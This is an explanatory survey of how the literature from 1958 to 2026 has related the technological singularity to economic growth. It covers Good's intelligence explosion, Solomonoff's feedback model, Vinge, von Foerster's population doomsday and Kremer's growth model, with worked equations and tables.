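# The technological singularity and economic change: how the literature has related them, 1958 to 2026

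## The technological and the economic meaning of singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict, usually because machines more intelligent than people are doing the inventing. The term "economic singularity" has two meanings. Some economists use it for a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth, while other writers use it for the point at which most people can no longer earn a living by working. Authors often write only "singularity", so readers new to the subject have to work out from context which of the three meanings applies.

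Some writers use "singularity" to mean an event in machine intelligence, and treat any economic change that follows as a consequence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of technology or the economy. The intelligence explosion is I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in intelligence. Other writers use "singularity" to mean a change in economic growth, with technology as one of its causes. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) applies the term to the Industrial Revolution and the start of farming, neither of which involved machine intelligence. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) describes the singularity as a sharp acceleration in economic growth caused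 by computation and artificial intelligence passing some boundary.

The same future can meet one of these definitions and not the other. If companies learned to run millions of copies of ordinary human-level minds, and the world economy started to double every few months, Hanson would call that a singularity. Yudkowsky would not call it an intelligence explosion, since nothing in it is smarter than a person. If a laboratory instead built a machine far more intelligent than any human but kept it isolated, so that it had no effect on economic growth, Yudkowsky would call that an intelligence explosion, but Hanson would not call it a singularity.

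Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that many authors mix several of them. He also noticed that the name leads some critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a quantity going to infinity, and so to dismiss the idea as unphysical. Some of the models do contain such an infinity, but most of the nine meanings don't need one.

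### Three questions about which comes first

People who ask whether the technology or the economy is "primary" may be asking any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

Whether the singularity is technological or economic may be a question of definition, which depends on what an observer would have to measure to know that it had happened. The measure could be the problem-solving ability of machines or the growth rate of world output. A definition based on output can still include technology. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers a definition of "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Under that definition, a brilliant machine that did not raise growth would not qualify.

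Technological and economic acceleration can each cause the other. Better technology, especially better AI, can speed up the research that produces still better technology (the research loop). Higher output pays for more machines and more research, which raise output again (the investment loop). Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay combines the two loops, arguing that a faster-growing economy would put more resources into developing computers, and that better computers would make the economy grow faster still.

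Or they may be asking whether the change shows first in the technology or in the economy. This is a question about evidence, and it is easy to mistake for the question of cause. A technology could cause everything that follows and still be noticed first in wages or company profits, because statistical offices measure those every month, while there is no agreed measure of machine intelligence.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defines and explains the singularity in technological terms, but one of the early symptoms he lists is economic. *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) defines the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and bases its forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The economic symptom is a change in the labour market, in which automation takes over higher and higher levels of work until the old predictions of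 technological unemployment come true. A reader could fairly cite Vinge for "technology comes first" or for "the economy shows it first", depending on whether the question was about the cause or the early signs.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the infinite date

Much of the argument about cause has taken the form of growth equations, and nearly all of them are relatives of one.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. The balance of a savings account that pays 3 percent a year, compounded continuously, doubles about every 23 years. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponential if the doubling time shrinks as the quantity gets bigger.

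Now let A stand for the thing that grows: technology, knowledge, machine capability, sometimes output itself. Write

dA/dt = kA^r

where the left side is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r measures how strongly A feeds back on its own growth. With r = 1 the gain is proportional to A, which is the savings account. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the gain, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, and the percentage growth rate climbs with A. That last case is hyperbolic growth.

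Take A = 1 at the start and k = 0.03, so that every version begins at 3 percent a year.

| r | A after 10 years | A after 30 years | A after 60 years | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.10 | 3.61 | never |
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.46 | 6.05 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 3.31 | 100 | at 66.7 years |
| 2 | 1.43 | 10 | – | at 33.3 years |

With r = 1, the quantity is about 2.7 after 33 years. With r = 2, it is 100 after 33 years and infinite four months later. For r = 2, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33.3 years. An equation whose solution reaches infinity at a definite date has a finite-time singularity. For any r above 1, with A starting at 1, the singularity is 1/((r − 1)k) years away. With r = 1.1, that is 333 years, so an exponent above 1 does not by itself mean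 that the singularity is close.

In the ten-year column, the four curves stand between 1.32 and 1.43, a gap that ordinary errors in historical data could easily hide. Estimating r from a record of growth therefore requires either a very long record or a good theory of what determines r.

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and says that modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality some time before the date at which it gives an infinite value. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, which also contain infinities; physicists take these as marking the limits of the theory and go on using it elsewhere. So a model's date is best read as the time by which something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of energy or a ceiling on what there is to discover, must have made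 it inaccurate. The model can still be right about the years before.

Sandberg found that published economic growth models usually use equations for knowledge that rule out infinity from the start, on the principle that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objected that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time. The objection seems sound, but such a model may also fail well before the rapid growth that makes it interesting.

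Ord adds two refinements. First, a rising growth rate is not enough to produce an infinity. If the gain in A is proportional to A × log A, growth is faster than any exponential, yet A stays finite at every date. Second, real feedback happens in rounds, because somebody has to design a system, build it and put it to work before it can help design the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and A cannot reach infinity however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely, which would make growth that accelerates for a while and then settles to a fast exponential more plausible than growth towards infinity at a finite date. These distinctions also matter for the phrase "explosive growth", which some authors use for growth far above past rates, often 30 percent a year or more, and others use for growth whose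 rate keeps rising.

The rule about infinities has one exception, which depends on the choice of measure. If a machine is scored by the average time between its mistakes, its score becomes infinite when it stops making them, whereas its percentage of right answers only reaches 100. Ord gives this example as a caution about measures of intelligence, for which no agreed scale exists.

### Where the exponent comes from

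The exponent r is a summary. Underneath it lie assumptions about how an economy turns inputs into goods and effort into ideas.

A production function is the rule that gives output for each combination of inputs. A bakery has ovens (capital, K), bakers (labour, L) and recipes (technology, A), and the rule states how many loaves come out. A common form is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output. The two-thirds on labour reflects the share of income that goes directly to wages in rich countries, which Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay also puts at about two thirds. Double the ovens alone and output rises by only 26 percent, because the bakers are now rushing between them. Double ovens and bakers and output doubles. Double the ovens and the bakers and also make the recipes twice as productive, and output quadruples. If higher output can buy more of all three, growth feeds on itself, and this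 is one way for an exponent above 1 to arise. Ordinarily the bakers are the obstacle, since money can buy an oven in a week but no one can manufacture a trained adult. Machines that do the bakers' work would remove it, which is why Sandberg concluded that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure the degree to which machines can replace people. It is the percentage by which producers or buyers increase their use of one input or good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, while left and right shoes have an elasticity of roughly zero, because extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. Two things are substitutes if the elasticity between them is above 1. If it is below 1, a shortage of either limits the benefit of having more of the other.

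The elasticity of substitution between computing and labour has a large effect on growth. Consider an economy in which the two enter production with equal weight, and one unit of each produces one unit of output. If computing rises to 100 units while labour stays the same, output rises to about 30 with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to only 1.98, and further computing can never raise it above 2. Substitution is also central to Nordhaus's analysis. He remarks that people may love their iPhones, but they cannot eat the electronic output. If information and ordinary goods substitute easily for each other, in what people buy or in how firms produce, growth will rise, perhaps extremely fast. If they don't, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy. Hanson gives the example of personal computers, whose power per dollar doubled every couple of years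 while people using word processors noticed only a small improvement.

Substitution also complicates the question of cause. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation of Nordhaus's in which labour is constant, technology makes capital more effective at a steady 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Technology causes economic growth to accelerate even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because the economy gradually shifts towards the input that is improving.

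The remaining piece is diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each further advance to need more research effort than the last. A household that wants to cut its heating bill saves a good deal with an afternoon of sealing draughts. The next saving takes a week in the loft, and the one after that a new boiler and a loan. Science seems to behave similarly, at least within a field. Ord sets out the standard equation for it, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

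dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is 1 or less because two teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is above zero because the easy ideas get used up as A grows, an effect called "fishing out". The exponent on A, 1 − β, is therefore below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. To keep technology growing exponentially, the number of researchers has to grow exponentially too. If λ and β are both 1, for instance, 3 percent annual growth in technology requires 3 percent more researchers every year, so 100 researchers must become 200 in about 23 years.

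The result changes if the number of researchers depends on A. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post on models of this kind, notes that they allow faster-than-exponential growth if higher output leads to a larger population. AI offers another route to such growth. If software does the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of computers, then doubling A also doubles the research workforce. In Ord's derivation, the exponent r on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, r is 1.2 and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls, even though software still does all the research.

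## Machine intelligence as the cause and the economy as what follows, 1958 to 1993

The people who first wrote about machines designing better machines were mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists, not economists. Most discussed the economy only where they had to, usually to ask who would pay for the machine or what people would do once it had taken their jobs.

The word "singularity" entered this literature through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, published in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". This progress and these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could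 not continue as people had known them.

Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence. It is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, and the passage around it is about whether future societies will still value abstract science. It contains nothing about intelligent machines or economic output. Ulam joins technology and the way people live with "and", without saying which changes the other. Von Neumann (1955) had been clearer in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the business magazine Fortune. He wrote that even smaller technological changes than those then in prospect had always transformed political and social relationships, which makes technology the cause.

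Von Neumann is also the one partial exception to the rule about economists. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Bochner (1958) places von Neumann's career in mathematics and connects him with theoretical economics only "to an extent". This seems a little grudging, since von Neumann had helped to found game theory and in the 1930s had built a well-known model of an expanding economy. That model has fixed methods of production and a constant growth rate, so it cannot approach a singularity. As far as Ulam's memoir shows, von Neumann never connected the model with the conversation.

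### From one good machine to an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, presented the idea of an intelligence explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), describes a machine, costing "say" $100 million, that is good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

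Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which appeared in the series *Advances in Computers* when Good was at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

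Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine can outdo human designers, but not that each new machine will improve on the last by a worthwhile amount. Suppose the best human scores 1 on some scale of intelligence and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 2. If its successors add 1, then a half, then a quarter, and so on, every machine is better than its designer but none reaches 4. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, which depends on the returns to research, and Good did not try to estimate those.

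In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note, he explained that by "explosive" he meant scientific progress far faster than any before it, so the term does not imply an infinite rate. He offered no measure of its effect on economic output.

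Good's 1958 lecture also implied that wages and profits would show almost no sign of the technology until it had arrived. He thought an artificial brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size, after which there would soon be a great many excellent ones. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

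Good's dates were too early. In the lecture he guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. These errors suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't show whether he was right about what it would do.

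### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

The physicist B. V. Bowden, who had sold early British computers, said on television in August 1962 that he saw no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. His objection was economic. If people are the cheapest computers available, nobody has a commercial reason to start the process that Good described.

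Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he wrote that if engineers could build one, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. His answer assumes that ability far above the human level costs little more than ability at the human level. His 1962 essay makes a similar assumption. Going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the expense many times, while going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage.

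Good gave no evidence for the doubling, and one of his notes to the 1962 essay suggests how it could fail. He wrote that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why human brains are no bigger, such as the difficulty of carrying a heavier head. But if the problem of organisation is real, twice the hardware might produce much less than twice the intelligence.

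Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, answered the same objection differently in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, so artificial intelligence would eventually be cheaper than human intelligence. Training the first very intelligent machine might be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because its owners could copy the first machine's memory. This is a better reply to Bowden than Good's, because it doesn't require a machine to be superhuman before it is worth having.

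Good based his valuation of an ultraintelligent machine on an economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. C. F. Carter, in a paper on the problems of economic growth, had put that value at no less than £100,000 million, or roughly three years of British national output at the time. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much. That is about three million years of British output, which is far too large to be a forecast of sales. Good chose the figure because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might instead make people redundant.

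At $10 for each artificial neuron, simulating the roughly ten billion neurons of a brain would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anybody would put up more than a millikeynes (£100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate then). The project therefore needed about 350 times the money he thought it could attract, and he remarked that even the smaller sum might be hard to get without building the machine first.

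He then argued that a very small chance of success would justify spending the millikeynes. A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so a one-in-a-billion chance would cover the cost on average. This works only if the machine's value is positive. If there is a comparable chance that the machine is worth minus a megakeynes, the same calculation weighs against building it, and Good left that possibility open in his remark about the sign.

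In Good's account, money is mainly an obstacle to building the first machine. He expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would perform feats impressive enough to encourage "the donation of large grants". This is the closest he came to describing an investment loop, but the money comes from donors, not from the machines' earnings. The obstacle shrinks once the first machine exists, because in the 1962 essay its task is to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good took a price from a paper about economic growth but did not use the growth theory.

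### Machine researchers on a fixed budget

Solomonoff was the first of these authors to express the feedback in equations. He had a physics degree from Chicago and was affiliated with Oxbridge Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), records in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and that he invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of prediction, in 1960. His article on time scales appeared in a management journal, *Human Systems Management*.

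In 1985, Solomonoff assumed that the work of computer scientists halved the cost of computing about every four years. If machines joined the research and their total capacity grew to equal that of all human computer scientists, the research community would double in size. Solomonoff assumed that it would then work twice as fast, so the cost of computing would halve in two years.

A simplified sum, which does not appear in his article, shows where this leads. Let machines do all the research from then on, and let each doubling of their speed halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and

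2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

so computing power reaches infinity after four years. The last column of the table shows the yearly cost if the laboratory replaces its whole set of machines with faster ones at every doubling, and each replacement costs the same.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years elapsed | Computing power | Yearly hardware bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 | 2 |
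| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024 | 512 |

By the tenth doubling, the laboratory refits itself in a day and a half, which is hard to believe of any factory. Cases like this prompt Ord's objection that each round of feedback takes time. A less obvious problem is that halving the interval between purchases doubles yearly spending, so the simple series needs either a budget that keeps doubling or improvements that cost nothing to install, such as better software.

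Solomonoff's own model avoids this by holding the budget fixed. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be yearly spending on research machines. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

The upper equation adds to the community whatever computing power the year's money buys. In the lower one, the left side is the proportional growth rate of x, so the price of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. Combining the two yields

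dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

Because c is squared, growth is hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. Solomonoff gave a wait of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. An exact solution puts each date about a tenth of a year sooner.

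Annual spending is therefore a constant in the model. Without it c would stay at 1, and the amount affects the date, but nothing the machines produce changes the budget. The community's growth becomes infinite only when the larger community speeds up the fall in the price of computing. With R = 0.1, this happens after about 11 years. Over the same period, the community would grow to 2.1 times its original size if the price never fell, and to 4.3 times if the price kept halving every four years, the old human pace.

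The spending required is also small. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity about 11 years after 2025.

Like Ord and Sandberg after him, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down. He still expected the research community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He thought the doubtful assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more such technologies would be discovered. His model also left out diminishing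 returns to research. If the terms λ and β from Jones's equation are added and the budget stays fixed, the model still reaches infinity as long as λ exceeds β, the same condition that Ord found for software improving itself. Solomonoff's conclusion is therefore less fragile than it looks from his equations, but he did not examine whether λ exceeds β.

None of this can start until a machine has roughly human ability in some fields, above all computer science. Solomonoff thought the critical bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years to develop. Here he did give the economy a causal role, as a hindrance. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that applied many stored facts about one field, had drawn bright graduate students away from general theory into industrial work.

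### Competition, and the jobs it automates

In Vinge's account, commerce has the opposite effect. He taught at San Diego State University and, as a novelist, had a wider audience than Good or Solomonoff. In a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, after which the world would be beyond human understanding (a claim Hanson later disputed). He developed the idea more fully in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

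Vinge took the word "singularity" from Ulam's memoir but used it in a somewhat different sense. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, an economic boom of any size would not count as the singularity without superhuman intelligence.

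Yet Vinge's reason for thinking the singularity would be hard to prevent is largely economic. He considered whether governments that understood the danger could forbid work toward the singularity, and concluded that a ban would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that is too attractive to give up. This holds even if nobody wants a superhuman machine, as long as each company or army wants the next improvement for fear that a rival will have it, because the improvements add up.

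Good had been more hopeful about rivals. In his 1962 essay, he wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He may have been joking, but his scenario skips the years before the machines exist, when people would have to reach an agreement. Vinge addresses those years, and his is the more serious treatment of the problem. His argument assumes that rivals cannot reliably check on each other, since a ban that everyone could verify would remove the fear of losing the race.

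Vinge defined the singularity by the technology, which he expected to keep developing because of economic competition. He did not estimate how much slower the hardware trend behind his thirty-year forecast would be with less competition, so his paper cannot show how much of the pace is due to economics.

The same competition drives the automation of ever higher-level jobs, which was Vinge's early sign in the labour market. He pointed to programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which already spared skilled people much of their routine work. He expected a steadily smaller elite to do the truly productive work. He also expected ideas to spread faster, so that even radical ones would soon become commonplace.

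Good had expected the loss of work to come later. In the 1958 lecture, people stop needing to work because the explosion has already happened, and in the 1962 essay, the unemployment comes from low-grade robots that the great machines have designed. He thought the great machines would have to offer useful economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had caused. In the next item in the same anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job. Solomonoff, who expected a century's worth of inventions to arrive in one year, did not discuss wages or employment.

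Vinge's order of events is more useful to an observer because it makes the automation of skilled work a sign to look for before superhuman machines exist. The sign is weak evidence, though, because firms have ordinary reasons to automate such work and would continue even if machine intelligence stopped short of the human level. Job losses among engineers and analysts would be consistent with an approaching singularity, but equally with Vinge's alternative, a glut of technical riches.

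## Population and output growth heading for infinity, from 1960

In November 1960, while Good was still working out what would follow from a machine that could design a better one, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in Science. All three were members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Without assuming any intelligent machines, they projected that the human population would reach infinity on the date in the title.

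The usual models of animal populations made growth slow down as numbers rose. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different, because people communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. If larger coalitions play better, growth per head should rise with the number of people. In the notation used earlier, their equation is

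dN/dt = a × N^r

where N is world population and r is above 1. They fitted its solution to 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an r of 2.01, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The 0.87 of a year gives 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

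The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The three remarked that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The curve fails when extended far enough into the past, because it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to birth control, and the article he wrote with two coauthors proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family to just over two children. They wrote less about causes. Either people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, they wrote, or they had always produced enough people to master their technology, and the curve fits both explanations equally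 well.

### Where the formula and the population parted

The table compares the population the formula predicts for the middle of each year, or for a specific month where one is given, with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 are those the economist Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The figure for 1999 appears in Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the one for 2026 in a Slovenian news report, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

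| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| October 1999 | 6.84 | 6.0 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For thirty years the population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern noted that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) estimates that the population fell behind in about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994, so the date depends a little on whose estimates one uses.

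Growth rates show an earlier departure from the formula. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, compared with the formula's 1.6 percent. In the 1970s it grew by 1.86 percent against 1.93, and in the 1980s by 1.81 against 2.40. The acceleration had therefore stopped about twenty years before the population fell below the formula's total, which it had exceeded until then because of its faster growth in the 1960s. On Friday, 13 November 2026, the population was roughly what the formula had predicted for 2004. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084 and then a decline.

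Von Foerster's doomsday date depends entirely on the claim that the growth rate per person rises with population, and that claim failed. Origo and UA.News both describe the growth in his model as exponential, which would give no doomsday.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's equation had no economics in it. Kremer, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added an economic explanation in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, writing for growth theorists. Their models already implied that a bigger population invents faster. Most of them saw this as a weakness of the models, but Kremer thought they should take it seriously.

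He began with farming on a fixed amount of land. Let A be technology and p population. Output is

Y = A × p^α

with α below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If α is two thirds, doubling the population raises output by 59 percent, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

Next comes an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Above some level of income per person, ȳ, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. The population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which gives

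p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two thirds the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1 percent better ends up feeding about 3 percent more people.

Kremer's last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Discovering an idea takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for everyone. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

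Putting the pieces together, the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and technology grows in proportion to population, so

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] × p²

This is von Foerster's equation with r equal to 2. Technology and population each drive the other's growth. In this simple version, income per person never rises because every improvement leads to more people, so world output grows only as fast as population.

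Kremer contrasted his account with that of Ester Boserup, who had argued that people adopt new methods when the population grows too large for the old ones to support. He replied that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. He also allowed for diminishing returns to research. In an extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With α at two thirds, the population's growth rate then rises in proportion to p^(2/3) instead of p. Population in the model still reaches infinity in finite time, because the growing number of inventors more than makes up for the shrinking percentage effect of each invention.

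To test the model, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The line accounted for 92 percent of the variation, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. Projecting that slope forward from the 1990 population gives an infinite population about 36 years later, again in 2026. Kremer did not make this projection because he expected births to fall first.

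Kremer's other test used regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer chose the research productivity that reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500, then calculated the densities the other regions should have reached.

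| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density from Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120 if size made no difference.

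That figure overstates the evidence somewhat. Larger landmasses also have more species to domesticate and more climates to farm in, and either could produce the same ranking. Archaeologists have disputed whether small numbers explain the Tasmanian losses. Kremer acknowledged that the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density and needs a research productivity about six times the one implied by the long-run test. Still, this is the only evidence in this line of work that does not depend on fitting a curve to a time series.

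### The same curve in output and share prices

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette worked at a geophysics institute in Los Angeles and published in the physics journal Physica A. Sornette had studied how materials crack and markets crash, looking for an acceleration that points to a critical date, and the two now looked for one in human history. They used population from the year 0 to 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output for the same years, and six share indices, including the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They got the output figures through Robin Hanson, who was fitting the same history with a series of separate exponential growth modes. Their bibliography includes Hanson but not Good or Vinge.

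A plain hyperbolic curve gave critical dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the Standard & Poor's index. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. The new curve fitted the population data much more closely and moved the date for population to 2056. After trying eight versions of the population data, they settled on 2052, give or take 10 years. The best fit to the Dow gave 2053.

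The agreement is less remarkable than they thought. The oscillating curve has seven adjustable parameters, and they fitted it to a population series that they themselves called small. They rejected most of the fits to the Dow because the parameters looked implausible, and kept five. The fit to the population data that stopped in 1970 disagreed with the rest. Their range also does not overlap with von Foerster's, whose upper limit was 2032. Both margins of error measure the scatter around a curve and leave out the chance that the curve is the wrong one.

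One of their extrapolations can already be checked. It put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, and the index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021. Steady growth of about 5.4 percent a year from the index's level in 2000 would have produced the same result, so the near match is only weak evidence for a singularity.

Like Solomonoff, they did not expect an infinity. They compared the critical date to a phase transition, such as water freezing, after which a system follows different rules. They thought new technology could not prevent the transition, because innovation helped drive the acceleration. Their scenarios, none of which involved machines that think, included a long recession as the Earth's ecosystems failed, with rich communities living behind fortifications. They also considered a shift from material wealth towards knowledge and art, and the settlement of other planets,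 followed by another singularity centuries later.

Population growth had been slowing for three decades when they wrote. They answered that growth in real systems slows before it becomes infinite, as friction stops a spinning coin, and that the slowdown meant the transition had begun. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any change in growth can be read as either the approach to the critical date or its arrival.

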